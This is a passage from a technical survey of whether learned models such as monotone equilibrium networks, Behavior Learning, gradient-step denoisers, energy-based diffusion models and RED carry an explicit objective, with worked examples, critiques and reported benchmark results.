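The network is a sum of terms, so an analyst can plot each one. In the pendulum model, the plotted gravity curve closely matched the true one. The plots are less reliable when the model includes an unrestricted pair term, because adding x² to the term for x and subtracting it from the pair term changes both plots without changing any prediction.

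### Stable fixed points without an objective

Monotone operators, which concern inner products and not the order of inputs and outputs, give a guarantee of another kind. Winston and Kolter (2020) use them in *Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, where the output of a layer is a list z that solves

z = g(Wz + Ux + b)

Here x is the input and g is an activation such as ReLU. Without a constraint on W, this equation can have more than one solution or none, even for single numbers. For example, z = max(2z + x, 0) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when x is −1, and none when x is 1.

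Winston and Kolter require that v·(v − Wv) be at least m|v|² for every vector v, with m greater than zero. They ensure this by writing W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ and training the matrices A and B without constraints. The requirement makes the solution for each input unique. Let d be the difference between two solutions for the same input. ReLU and similar activations are proximal operators of convex penalties, which implies that d·(d − Wd) cannot be positive. The requirement on W makes the same quantity at least m|d|², so d is zero. A similar argument shows that the solution moves by at most |UΔx|/m when the input changes by Δx.

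Whether the solution also minimises something depends on B. If W is symmetric and g is ReLU, then z minimises

½z·(z − Wz) − z·(Ux + b)

over all lists with no negative entries. The part B − Bᵀ is a rotation like the one in the earlier map without a potential, and it generally destroys this objective. Take W with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let the input enter unchanged. The condition holds with m = 1, and the input (4, 2) has the single solution (1, 3). Near that input the output is ½(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), whose Jacobian is not symmetric. The layer is perfectly stable, yet it is not the gradient of any function.

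In *Learning Maximally Monotone Operators for Image Recovery*, Pesquet, Repetti, Terris and Wiaux (2021) apply the same theory to plug-and-play reconstruction. They train a denoiser J with a penalty that discourages 2J(y) − y from increasing distances. If 2J(y) − y never increases distances, J(y) is the unique x that satisfies x + A(x) = y for some monotone operator A (which may assign several values to a point). If A is the gradient of a convex regulariser, J is its proximal operator. If A contains a rotation, the reconstruction can still converge to a point where A balances the pull of the measurements, which may be all an engineer needs, but there is no regulariser to inspect to find out which images the reconstruction favours.

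### A network made of utility problems

Behavior Learning, the framework of Ma and colleagues, specifies much more of the objective. Its basic unit is a block that takes a situation x and a possible response y and returns a score:

B(x, y) = λ₀ tanh(U(x, y)) − λ₁ max(C(x, y), 0) − λ₂|T(x, y)|

U is a utility. C is a limit, such as a budget, and the response breaks it when C is positive. T is a condition that should equal zero, such as the consistency of a belief. In a single-block model all three are typically quadratic polynomials, and the non-negative weights λ set their importance. A block can contain several terms of each kind. Larger models feed the scores of one layer of blocks into the next, usually with linear expressions in place of the quadratics.

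The final score, BL(x, y), determines the probability of each response through a Gibbs distribution:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(BL(x, y)/τ)

If two responses score 2 and 1 and the temperature τ is 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost always does. The model's choice probabilities maximise the expected score plus τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. The network therefore has an explicit objective that is exact in the sense used so far.

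Ma and colleagues justify the names of the terms with a theorem about penalties. Under technical conditions, any strict local solution to the problem "maximise U subject to C ≤ 0 and T = 0" is also a local maximum of the block for some positive weights. The converse does not hold, so a trained block may violate the constraints that one reads from it.

Consider a buyer whose utility from spending y is tanh(y) and whose budget is 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the block's best response is to spend exactly 1. With a weight of 0.2, it is to spend about 1.44, because the extra utility outweighs the penalty. Describing this second block as "maximise utility subject to the budget" would be wrong, because the budget is not a hard limit.

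Ma and colleagues tested whether the penalties can hold. They used a penalty to make a block keep the squared length of its 64-number response equal to that of its input. With a weight of 25 and a temperature of 0.01, the two matched to within about 0.01. But they supplied the condition themselves and removed the utility term. The test therefore shows that a strong penalty enforces a known condition when there is no competing term, which is much easier than learning the condition and its strength from data.

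### When the reading is unique

A formula is of limited use if a very different one fits equally well. Ma and colleagues address this with a variant called Identifiable Behavior Learning, which replaces the penalty max(C, 0) with softplus(C) and |T| with T². The main theorem says that if two such networks of the same architecture compute the same score everywhere, their parameters are the same, except that the sign of any T can flip. It rests on four assumptions about the network's components, which are the individual terms in a single block and whole blocks in a larger network:

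- Different parameters always give different components, apart from those sign flips.
- No component is a weighted sum of other, different components.
- The network contains no duplicate components and none with zero weight.
- The components follow a fixed order.

In a second theorem, Ma and colleagues show that if the range of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, the ideal training loss has a unique minimiser, up to the same sign flips. For models that only choose among categories, they also treat scores that differ by a positive factor as equivalent. If a network of this kind generated the data, the estimated parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows.

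The blocks as Ma and colleagues define them do not satisfy the second assumption, which is much stronger than it looks. T² and (2T)² are different components, but a weight of 4 on T² gives exactly the same score as a weight of 1 on (2T)². In larger networks, one can double every λ in a final-layer block and halve the block's output weight without changing the network's output. Fixing the scale of each component would remove these particular ambiguities. Without such a rule, the λ's do not measure how important each constraint is to the model, which is one of the first things a reader would want to learn from them.

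The theorem about constrained problems also no longer applies with the smooth penalties, because it relies on the sharp corners of max(C, 0) and |T|. With softplus and a weight of 0.5, the buyer who stopped at a budget of 1 now spends about 1.25. The variant with the uniqueness theorem therefore has the blocks furthest from true constrained problems.

Ma and colleagues also prove that the variant can recover the right probabilities when no fixed-size network is correct, provided the network grows with the data. The theorem is about predictions and does not imply that the blocks converge to any particular utility or budget, although Ma and colleagues describe it as recovering the ground-truth model.

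### Accuracy and training time

In tests by Ma and colleagues, this degree of legibility did not reduce accuracy by much. They compared a single-block version and a shallow version with ten other methods on ten datasets, which had 182 to 48,842 examples and covered subjects from credit risk to telescope readings. They tuned most methods with 50 trials per dataset and ran each with eight random seeds. The two versions came second and third in average rank on macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. The shallow version did better than an ordinary multilayer network, and its difference from the best methods was not statistically significant.

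They then compared Behavior Learning with an energy-based multilayer network, a black-box model that also scores responses. They used images of digits and clothing (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), news articles (AG News) and reviews (Yelp). The two models had similar numbers of parameters, between about 130,000 and 400,000. The results with two layers were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Behavior Learning | Accuracy, energy-based network | Training time, Behavior Learning | Training time, energy-based network |
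|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.05% | 98.11% | 123 s | 103 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.96% | 88.88% | 114 s | 78 s |
| AG News | 89.22% | 89.29% | 22 s | 16 s |
| Yelp | 91.39% | 91.32% | 180 s | 179 s |

The accuracies are practically the same. Ma and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight, which is fair for Yelp but not for the other datasets. With three layers, Behavior Learning took 34% longer to train on MNIST, 52% longer on Fashion-MNIST and 55% longer on AG News. At that depth, its accuracy on the two image datasets was 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points lower.

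These results are little evidence of legibility, because nobody has read the accurate models. The search for the best shallow network covered first layers of 24 to 40 blocks, each with its own utility, budget and belief terms. For the text datasets, the inputs were 128 numerical summaries of word frequencies, which have no everyday names, so a budget constraint over them can be written as a formula but explains little.

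### Does a good fit reveal a utility?

Behavior Learning can fit data that no utility maximiser produced. Suppose that y is tomorrow's rainfall and x is today's air pressure. If we define the "utility" of each amount of rain as τ log p(y | x), the Gibbs distribution reproduces p(y | x) exactly. The same construction works for any distribution with positive probabilities. Ma and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate every continuous distribution of this kind on a bounded region, so a close fit cannot show that a utility maximiser produced the data, which is a milder form of the bottle-cap problem.

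The proof sets the weights on all the constraints to zero and keeps a weighted sum of tanh terms, which is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Ma and colleagues note that keeping only the inequality penalties gives something "highly similar to a standard MLP" (multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of network). Adding terms makes a block more flexible but harder to interpret, so a block is informative only when it has few terms.

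The economic reading is better justified when the system solves the optimisation problem itself. *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* describes controllers for vehicle fleets, inventories and robots whose lower level has an explicit objective, learned from a small set of expert demonstrations. When a controller optimises an objective at every step, that objective determines its decisions, whether or not the experts had the same one in mind.

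The representative buyer that Ma and colleagues read from the Boston housing data has no such support. The single-block model predicts a neighbourhood's median home value, and the largest terms in the buyer's utility are

−0.56P² − 0.6R + 0.57RP

where P is the price and R the average number of rooms. They conclude that price lowers utility in a nearly quadratic way and that rooms change this effect. Crime appears only in the belief term, which they take as a sign that buyers see it as influencing other people's behaviour, not their own preferences.

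The terms that involve P, considered alone, are highest when P is about 0.51R. This value can be described equally well as the price at which the buyer's utility peaks or as the price that a linear regression predicts from the number of rooms. The data give no reason to prefer the first description, since no buyer chooses a neighbourhood's median price. The formula also leaves out most of the model. A full quadratic in 12 variables has 91 terms, and Ma and colleagues kept between two and five from each polynomial. The uniqueness theorem does not apply either, because this model uses the original penalties, which have sharp corners.

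The deeper housing models include one with two blocks followed by one, and another with layers of five, three and one. After training, Ma and colleagues gave the blocks labels such as "Location-Sensitive Buyer" and "Risk-Sensitive Buyer", and matched them to findings in economics. This raises a more basic doubt, because qualitative labels like these are easy to find for almost any list of weights.

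The printed weights look much like random starting values. All the λ's lie between 0.997 and 1.004. A common default in the software library PyTorch draws the initial weights of a layer with n inputs from the range ±1/√n, which is ±0.29 for 12 inputs, ±0.45 for five and ±0.58 for three. Every coefficient in the two deeper models falls within its layer's range, allowing for rounding. The first two blocks are also nearly identical in the two models, often to the second decimal place, which would be unlikely if training had shaped them separately. Most likely, both models began from the same random numbers and training barely changed them. If so, the named buyers reflect those random numbers and not the Boston housing market. Retraining the models from several starting points and checking whether the same buyers reappear would settle the question.

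## The case for requiring only an energy function

Convex networks need non-negative weights, and Behavior Learning needs blocks of a prescribed kind. Advocates of energy functions consider both restrictions unnecessary. They let an ordinary network return a single number for each input and use the gradient of that number to decide what the model does. The result is a gradient field whatever the weights are. An analyst can find the function's value at an image just by running the network, without solving a convex problem.

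### A denoiser that steps down a learned function

Cohen, Blau and colleagues (2021), in *It Has Potential*, built denoisers this way. Their network g turns an image into a number, and the denoiser is

D(x) = x − ∇g(x)

The output D(x) is the result of one step of gradient descent on g, so D is called a gradient-step denoiser. It is trained like any other denoiser, by comparing its output with clean images. To reconstruct an image from measurements, Cohen and colleagues minimise the misfit to those measurements plus a multiple of g. Their algorithm can compute this total, so it checks the total after every step and shortens any step that did not lower it enough. Their algorithm converged in all of their tests, while a plug-and-play algorithm with an ordinary denoiser diverged.

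Cohen and colleagues tried three versions of the regulariser g: an unrestricted network, an input-convex one, and the difference of two input-convex ones. The unrestricted version was the most accurate at deblurring and enlarging photographs, and beat the convex version by 0.3 to 0.7 decibels. Learned proximal networks do not require g to be convex, so this gap is weaker evidence against them than it seems. However, the difference of two convex networks can also represent non-convex functions, and it did worse than the convex version on the larger set of photographs. The limit on g's shape is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap.

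Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play*, found that a standard network with a single output made a poor g. They started instead from an ordinary denoising network N, which turns an image into an image, and set

g(x) = ½|x − N(x)|²

An image that N would leave unchanged has an energy of zero. To find the gradient, write r = x − N(x), and let J be the Jacobian of N. A small change in pixel j changes rⱼ directly and also changes every output of N, so

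∂g/∂xⱼ = rⱼ − Σᵢ (∂Nᵢ/∂xⱼ) rᵢ

The sum is entry j of Jᵀr, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Therefore ∇g = r − Jᵀr, and

D(x) = N(x) + Jᵀ(x − N(x))

The denoiser is the network's output N plus a correction that makes the sum a gradient field. A backward pass through the network computes the correction without storing the Jacobian J.

A small example shows what the correction does. The map

N(x, y) = (½x + ½y, −½x + ½y)

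shrinks every vector and turns it clockwise by 45 degrees, so it has no potential. Here g = ¼(x² + y²), the correction is (−½y, ½x), and D(x, y) = (½x, ½y). The shrinking remains and the rotation is gone. Unlike discarding the antisymmetric part of a Jacobian, this also works when N is nonlinear, because D comes from a scalar function in the first place.

In principle, the constraint need not reduce accuracy at all. The denoiser with the smallest squared error is, by a result called Tweedie's formula,

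x + σ²∇log p_σ(x)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_σ is the probability distribution of the noisy images. This is already a gradient-step denoiser, with g = −σ² log p_σ. Since N can be any network, the form ½|x − N(x)|² can represent this g up to a constant. Tests agree with the theory. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2022), in *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization*, report a PSNR of 31.28 for their gradient-step denoiser and 31.21 for the same network without the constraint, at a noise level of 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

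Tweedie's formula also gives g a meaning: it approximates the negative logarithm of the prior after noise has blurred it. Take the earlier signal that is either −1 or +1. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the best denoiser is tanh(4y), and

g(y) = ½y² − ¼ log cosh(4y)

This function has two valleys, very close to −1 and +1, so a plot of it shows what clean signals look like. But when the noise has standard deviation 1, the best denoiser is tanh(y), and g has a single valley at 0, a value that no clean signal takes. Even a perfectly trained energy can therefore mislead a reader who ignores the noise level used in training.

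### When one step is also an exact minimum

A gradient-step denoiser D moves downhill on g but usually does not reach a minimum, so g is not strictly an objective that its output minimises. D does have such an objective if it is also a proximal operator. Since D is the gradient of ½|x|² − g(x), Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem requires that function to be convex, so g must never curve upwards more sharply than ½|x|².

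In their 2022 paper, Hurault and colleagues use a stricter condition that is easier to work with. They require ∇g to have a Lipschitz constant L below 1, so that moving x by some distance changes ∇g by at most L times that distance. The denoiser is then invertible, and its regulariser is

R(x) = g(D⁻¹(x)) − ½|D⁻¹(x) − x|²

In the rotation example, g(x) = ¼|x|², L = ½ and D⁻¹(x) = 2x, so R(x) = ½|x|². The same denoiser takes one gradient step down ¼|x|² and exactly solves the proximal problem for ½|x|², so anyone who reports a recovered function needs to specify which one.

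*Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction* (2026) shows only that a gradient-step denoiser with L below 1 is a proximal operator on the set of images it can output. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (2026) removes that limitation by proving that every image is an output if the bound on L holds over the whole space, but making the bound hold is still difficult.

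It is hard to derive a Lipschitz constant for ∇g from that of N, so Hurault and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that discourages the Jacobian of ∇g from stretching any vector by a factor of more than 0.9. They estimate the largest stretch by multiplying a vector by the Jacobian 50 times, but only at training images. The largest values they found on test images were as follows.

| Noise level (of 255) | No penalty | Mild penalty |
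|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.47 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 3.27 | 1.19 |

A penalty ten times stronger kept every tested value below 1, but lowered the PSNR at noise level 25 from 31.28 to 30.64. Hurault and colleagues also checked the bound at every image their reconstruction algorithms visited. This is good practice, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds throughout a convex region, as the theorem requires. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* describes the worst case over all images as infeasible to compute. In that paper's experiment, which used milder noise, the penalty reduced PSNR from 37.855 to 37.347. One algorithm requires L below ½. Moving the image only half as far towards the denoiser's output met this requirement and gave a PSNR of 34.169, compared with 30.458 for the noisy images.

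The loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because the ideal denoiser can violate the bound L < 1. In the two-valued example, tanh(4y) has a slope of 4 at zero, so ∇g has a slope of −3 there. This denoiser is still a proximal operator, because tanh(4y) never decreases. The bound excludes it by limiting both upward and downward curvature in g, although only upward curvature can stop D from being a proximal operator. The measurements in the table don't distinguish upward from downward curvature, so a value of 3.27 doesn't show that the denoiser has no regulariser.

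The bound also weakens the case against convexity. *Convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser and unconstrained regularization parameter* (2023) shows that adding ½|x|² · L/(L + 1) to R makes it convex. With L below 1, R can therefore curve downwards at most half as much as a learned proximal network's regulariser. According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, a gradient-step denoiser that satisfies the bound is just another way to parameterise convex functions.

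Defenders can answer that the bound is optional, because the 2021 algorithm of Hurault and colleagues needs only a finite Lipschitz constant, not one below 1. The algorithm lowers the misfit plus a multiple of g by alternating between a gradient step on g and a step that fits the measurements. If the stricter bound fails, the analyst may lose R but still has g. N can also be almost any differentiable network that already denoises well.

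### Diffusion models with an energy

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise. By Tweedie's formula, the prediction is approximately a negative multiple of the score, the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of images at noise level t.

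Most diffusion models output one number per pixel directly, and nothing makes the result a gradient field. An energy-parameterised model instead outputs a single number, E(x, t), and uses ∇E(x, t) as its noise prediction. Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, explain that the training loss stays the same and that the model then defines a distribution at every noise level:

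p(x, t) ∝ exp(−E(x, t)/σ_t)

Here σ_t is the scale of the noise. Apart from differences in scaling, such a model is a family of gradient-step denoisers, one for each noise level. According to *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Salimans and Ho first made such models work on images in 2021 by choosing the architecture carefully, but their results were noticeably worse than those of unconstrained models.

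### Attention as descent on an energy

The Energy Transformer applies the idea to attention, the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, moves information between the pieces of its input, called tokens. In ordinary attention, a token forms a list of numbers called a query, compares it with a key from each of the other tokens, and receives a weighted average of a third set of lists, called values. Better matches get larger weights. Now consider the energy

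E(q) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β kᵢ·q)

where q is the query, the kᵢ are the keys and β sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. Its negative gradient is

Σᵢ wᵢkᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

This is attention in which the keys also serve as the values. The full model adds a second energy that pulls tokens towards stored patterns, and it updates the tokens repeatedly to lower the total energy. Its keys also depend on the tokens, so the gradient has an extra term for how the keys change with the tokens.

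Not every scalar function guarantees that such a network will settle. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, explain the condition for associative memories, a family of networks that retrieve stored patterns by lowering an energy. Each layer has an internal state and a vector of activations, and the state moves against the gradient of the energy with respect to the activations. The activations must be the gradient of a convex function of the state, but the energy itself need not be convex. If v is the velocity of the state and H is the convex function's matrix of second derivatives, the energy changes at a rate proportional to −v·(Hv), which is never positive because the function is convex.

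A forum post, *Exciting New Interpretability Paper!*, says a transformer of this kind is interpretable without extra work, because people can display its tokens, weights and energy gradients as images and watch them change. A reply to the post calls the lack of separate values a big downgrade for tasks that move a lot of information. The designers could not simply restore separate values, because the Jacobian of the attention output with respect to the query would then be β times the weighted covariance between values and keys. That matrix is generally not symmetric, so the output would no longer be a gradient. The reply also doubts that viewing individual neurons would help much in a network with ten billion of them, a difficulty that remains even when the whole layer has an energy function.

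### Comparing, correcting and combining outputs

With an energy function, anyone can compare two outputs by subtraction. If the energy is the negative log-probability up to an unknown constant, subtracting one energy from another cancels the constant. An image with an energy of 3 is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the model as one with an energy of 5.

The same subtraction can correct a sampler. A common way to draw samples from an energy is Langevin dynamics, which takes a step downhill and adds random noise ξ:

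x′ = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ

Any fixed step size η gives biased samples. For E(x) = ½x², the correct variance is 1, but with η = 0.5 the samples settle at a variance of 4/3, however long the process runs. The Metropolis–Hastings rule removes the bias by treating x′ as a proposal and accepting it with probability

min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x))

where q(x′|x) is the probability density of proposing x′ from x. If the sampler rejects x′, it stays at x. *Robust MIMO Channel Estimation Using Energy-Based Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) uses such corrections when estimating how radio signals travel between devices with several antennas.

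A model that outputs only a score does not provide the E that this rule needs. In *Score-Based Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, Aloui, Hasan and colleagues (2025) therefore learn the acceptance probabilities separately. Sjöberg and colleagues instead add up the model's noise predictions along a path from x to x′. If the predictions are not a gradient field, the sum depends on the path. For the earlier map (2x + y, −x + 2y), the two routes along the sides of the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give 1 and 3.

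This inconsistency may not matter much for sampling. Sjöberg and colleagues found that their approximate correction improved samples by about as much as a true energy did. On a toy problem, the correction also estimated energy differences more accurately than a trained energy model. Better sampling alone is therefore a weak reason to require an energy. A stronger one is that an energy ranks all outputs consistently, which path-dependent differences cannot guarantee.

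Energies also make it possible to combine models without retraining. Adding two energies multiplies the corresponding distributions, which favours outputs that are likely under both models. For example, Dai and Du describe adding an energy for plausible robot movements to energies for a destination and for avoiding obstacles.

Diffusion models complicate the multiplication of distributions, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. Suppose two models both describe a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their product has variance ½, and adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 1.5. If each distribution receives the noise before they are multiplied, the product has variance 1. A standard diffusion sampler that adds the two models' predictions therefore follows the wrong sequence of distributions. If the models output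 energies, the sum of the energies at each noise level still defines a distribution that a corrected sampler can target, and this distribution approaches the product of the original two as the noise disappears.

Dai and Du add that separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone has to choose how to weight them. Adding two energies conditioned on different attributes also counts the general prior twice. Subtracting one copy of the unconditional energy corrects the double counting if the attributes are independent given the image.

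### What an energy leaves undetermined

Converting an energy E into a probability requires dividing exp(−E) by its total over all possible outputs. This total, the normalising constant, is infeasible to compute for images. Defenders of requiring only an energy function reply that the constant cancels when comparing outputs, correcting a sampler or multiplying distributions. It still matters when averaging distributions. In an example from Dai and Du, adding two unnormalised densities gave the broader one a weight of about 0.72 instead of the intended 0.5.

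The constant also matters if the energy depends on an input x as well as an output y. Adding any function of x to E(x, y) leaves every prediction unchanged, so the energies of outputs for different inputs cannot be compared. Convex networks partly share this problem, since Fang and colleagues also recover their regulariser only up to an additive constant. A convex energy would make the normalising constant easier to estimate, but their regulariser usually isn't convex.

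Local minima are a clearer drawback. Only the convex version of the energy used by Cohen and colleagues guarantees that descent approaches the lowest possible value. With the two-valley energy above, descent from 0.1 ends near +1 and descent from −0.1 ends near −1, so the output depends on the starting point as well as the energy. Defenders can fairly reply that an accurate energy for such data should have two valleys, and that reconstruction with a learned proximal network can also end in a poor local minimum. Hurault and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that two algorithms with the same objective almost always reached the same local minimum. This result is reassuring for deblurring, where the blurred photograph is a good starting point, but much less so for tasks without a natural one.

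The most serious gap is that the energy alone doesn't determine the output of a descent that stops early. Gradient descent on g(x) = ¼x², starting at 4 with step size 1, gives 2 after one step and 1 after two, while the minimum is 0. Predicting the output therefore requires the starting point, step size and number of steps as well as the energy. Different energies can also produce the same output, since a single step on ⅜x² from the same start gives 1 too. Real systems do stop early. Hoover and colleagues point out that diffusion models run for a set number of steps, without the guarantee of reaching a minimum that associative memories have. Even the 2021 algorithm of Hurault and colleagues, which does converge, finishes with an extra denoising step that moves the image away from the point it converged to.

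Training can hide the gap between the distribution an energy defines and the one its sampler produces. Suppose a developer adjusts a in the energy ½ax² until Langevin samples with η = 0.5 have a variance of 1, matching the data. This gives a = 2. The samples have the right variance, but the energy defines a distribution with a variance of ½, because a was adjusted to compensate for the sampler's bias.

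Defenders can fairly reply to this example that the usual training loss for diffusion models fits the gradient of the energy without running the sampler. Accept-or-reject steps can also remove the bias at generation time if the sampler runs for long enough, and an associative memory can run until it settles. If none of these is practical, the sampler is at least a short, explicit program that an analyst can study alongside the energy. In a diffusion model, though, that means studying a different energy at every noise level. An image may have low energy at the last level even though the sampler almost never produces it, because the earlier levels lead the sampler elsewhere.

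## The case for leaving the network unconstrained

Some researchers would train whichever network performs best, without building in an objective, and estimate one afterwards if anyone needs it. Much of their evidence comes from image reconstruction, where denoisers with no objective have worked well for more than a decade.

### Denoisers that were nobody's proximal operator

Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg introduced plug-and-play in 2013, replacing the proximal operator in ADMM with an existing denoiser. A common choice was BM3D, which finds similar patches in an image and filters them together. Nobody derived BM3D from a regulariser, so it is unclear what plug-and-play minimises when it uses BM3D. Reehorst and Schniter nevertheless report that plug-and-play works very well in most cases.

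Meinhardt, Moeller and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Proximal Operators*, used a neural network as the denoiser. They trained it to remove noise, then applied it unchanged to photographs with several kinds of blur and to demosaicking, which fills in the colours a camera sensor misses at each pixel. The results came close to those of networks trained for one specific task. Meinhardt and colleagues could not prove that the iterations converge, but found that they usually do. They did prove that four common algorithms, given the same continuous denoiser f and step size t, can settle only at points where

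x = f(x − tHᵀ(Hx − m))

Here H again represents the physics of the device and m the measurements. Even without an objective, a reconstruction can therefore be defined as an image that the denoiser restores exactly after a small step towards the measurements.

Later methods moved further from optimisation. The June 2026 survey *Learned iterative networks* describes networks that copy the steps of an optimisation algorithm but learn some of its components from data. It lists them among the most successful approaches to reconstruction.

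### An objective that the algorithm did not minimise

Romano, Elad and Milanfar tried to supply the missing objective with a method called Regularization by Denoising (RED). For a denoiser f, they defined the regulariser

R(x) = ½x·(x − f(x))

and claimed that its gradient is simply x − f(x). An algorithm could then minimise the misfit plus a multiple of R just by running the denoiser. The claim assumed that f is locally homogeneous, meaning that brightening an image by a tiny percentage brightens the output by the same percentage.

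Reehorst and Schniter worked out the gradient and got a different answer:

∇R(x) = x − ½f(x) − ½Jᵀx

where J is the Jacobian of f. Local homogeneity implies that Jx = f(x), so the two formulas agree everywhere only if J is symmetric. Choosing another regulariser would not help. If x − f(x) were the gradient of any function, J would have to be symmetric.

The earlier map N(x, y) = (½x + ½y, −½x + ½y), which shrinks vectors and turns them by 45 degrees, shows what goes wrong. With N as the denoiser, R is ¼(x² + y²). Suppose the measurement is (5, 0) and the objective is half the squared distance to it plus R. The minimum is at (3⅓, 0), where the objective is about 4.17. But the RED algorithm settles at (3, −1), where the objective is 5, even if it starts at the minimum.

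Reehorst and Schniter saw similar behaviour on a photograph of a starfish, with a median filter as the denoiser. The algorithm settled, but the objective did not fall along the way. They also measured the Jacobians of six denoisers on 17 small image patches. Dividing their figures by four gives the share of each Jacobian's squared size that lies in its antisymmetric part. This share is zero for a gradient field and 100% for a quarter-turn.

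| Denoiser | Antisymmetric share |
|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 0% |
| DnCNN, a neural network | 0.4% |
| TNRD, a trained network | 0.9% |
| Non-local means | 6.3% |
| BM3D | 30.5% |
| Median filter | 37.5% |

Only wavelet thresholding, which applies a rule like soft thresholding to a transformed image, is a gradient field. A small share did not make the RED formula accurate either. For DnCNN, the squared error in the claimed gradient was 1.76 times the squared size of the true gradient, mainly because DnCNN is not locally homogeneous enough.

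### Why the missing objective did little harm

The RED algorithms use only x − f(x) and never evaluate R. According to Reehorst and Schniter, they work because x − f(x) approximates the gradient of −σ² log p_σ(x). By Tweedie's formula, the two are equal for the best possible denoiser. A good denoiser comes close, even if its x − f(x) is not the gradient of any function. How well the algorithms work therefore depends on how far f is from the best denoiser, and a small asymmetry is just one kind of error.

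Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, make a related argument precise. Let s be a diffusion model's estimate of the score ∇log p at one noise level. They prove that, if s has a finite average squared size, there is exactly one way to write it as

s = ∇φ + r, where ∇·(pr) = 0

The condition on the remainder r means that if samples from p move along r, as many enter any small region as leave it, so their distribution stays the same.

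Up to a constant, the usual training loss is the average squared distance between s and the true score. Substituting the split gives

E|s − ∇log p|² = E|∇φ − ∇log p|² + E|r|²

The cross term is twice the integral of pr·∇(φ − log p). Integrating by parts shows that it is zero, because ∇·(pr) is zero. Training therefore penalises the error in the gradient part and the size of the remainder separately. A network that reached the smallest possible loss would be a gradient field even if it were not constrained to be one. In any network, the average squared remainder is at most the average squared error in the score.

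For example, let x and y be independent and normal with variances 4 and 1. The field (−4y, x) moves points around ellipses of constant density, so it is a pure remainder. The ordinary rotation (−y, x) is not, because it carries points from one ellipse to another. It splits into

(−y, x) = (0.6y, 0.6x) + 0.4(−4y, x)

The first term is the gradient of 0.6xy and would distort the samples. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, 2026) states the split with the simpler condition ∇·r = 0. The rotation also meets that condition, so it could wrongly count as harmless here.

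Horvat and Pfister conclude that a model samples exactly if and only if its gradient part equals the true score. A model therefore doesn't have to be a gradient field, since it can also include any remainder of the right kind, and being one isn't enough, since it can be the gradient of the wrong function. This is the best theoretical argument against the constraint, at least for someone who only wants good samples.

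### The size of the remainder in practice

In *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022), Chao, Sun and colleagues measured the antisymmetric share in an unconstrained diffusion model on four sets of small images. The share ranged from 0.07% to 0.23%, compared with 0.4% for DnCNN. The two measurements are not quite comparable, because Chao and colleagues used the Jacobian of the score. The score is proportional to the denoiser's output minus its input, and subtracting the input adds a large symmetric term to the Jacobian.

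They also trained a version with an energy function and a version with a penalty on asymmetry. They compared these with the unconstrained model using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the scores after 1,000 steps were 2.50 for the unconstrained model, 2.48 with the penalty and 10.97 with the energy function. The penalty cut the antisymmetric share from 0.19% to 0.08%, and image quality barely changed.

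The asymmetry did slow sampling. With a solver that chooses its own step sizes, the penalised model needed 124 evaluations of the network and the unconstrained one needed 170. Chao and colleagues attribute this to rotation, which moves samples sideways. Their energy model's poor score is weaker evidence, because it may be due to its particular architecture. Horvat and Pfister describe the 2021 experiments of Salimans and Ho as showing similar image quality with and without the constraint. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* describes the results less favourably. There is a similar dispute about networks that predict the forces on atoms directly.

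The ideal output of a model is not always a gradient field. *Give Me a Brake!* (Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara, 2026) studies models that do not receive the noise level of their input. The ideal output is then an average of the ideal outputs for every noise level, weighted by how plausible each level is for that input. Each of these outputs is a gradient, but the weights change from input to input. If w is such a weight and ∇φ is the output it multiplies, the Jacobian of w∇φ includes the term ∇φ(∇w)ᵀ, which is generally not symmetric. If this asymmetry remains after averaging, a model that can output only the gradient of an energy has an error that training cannot remove.

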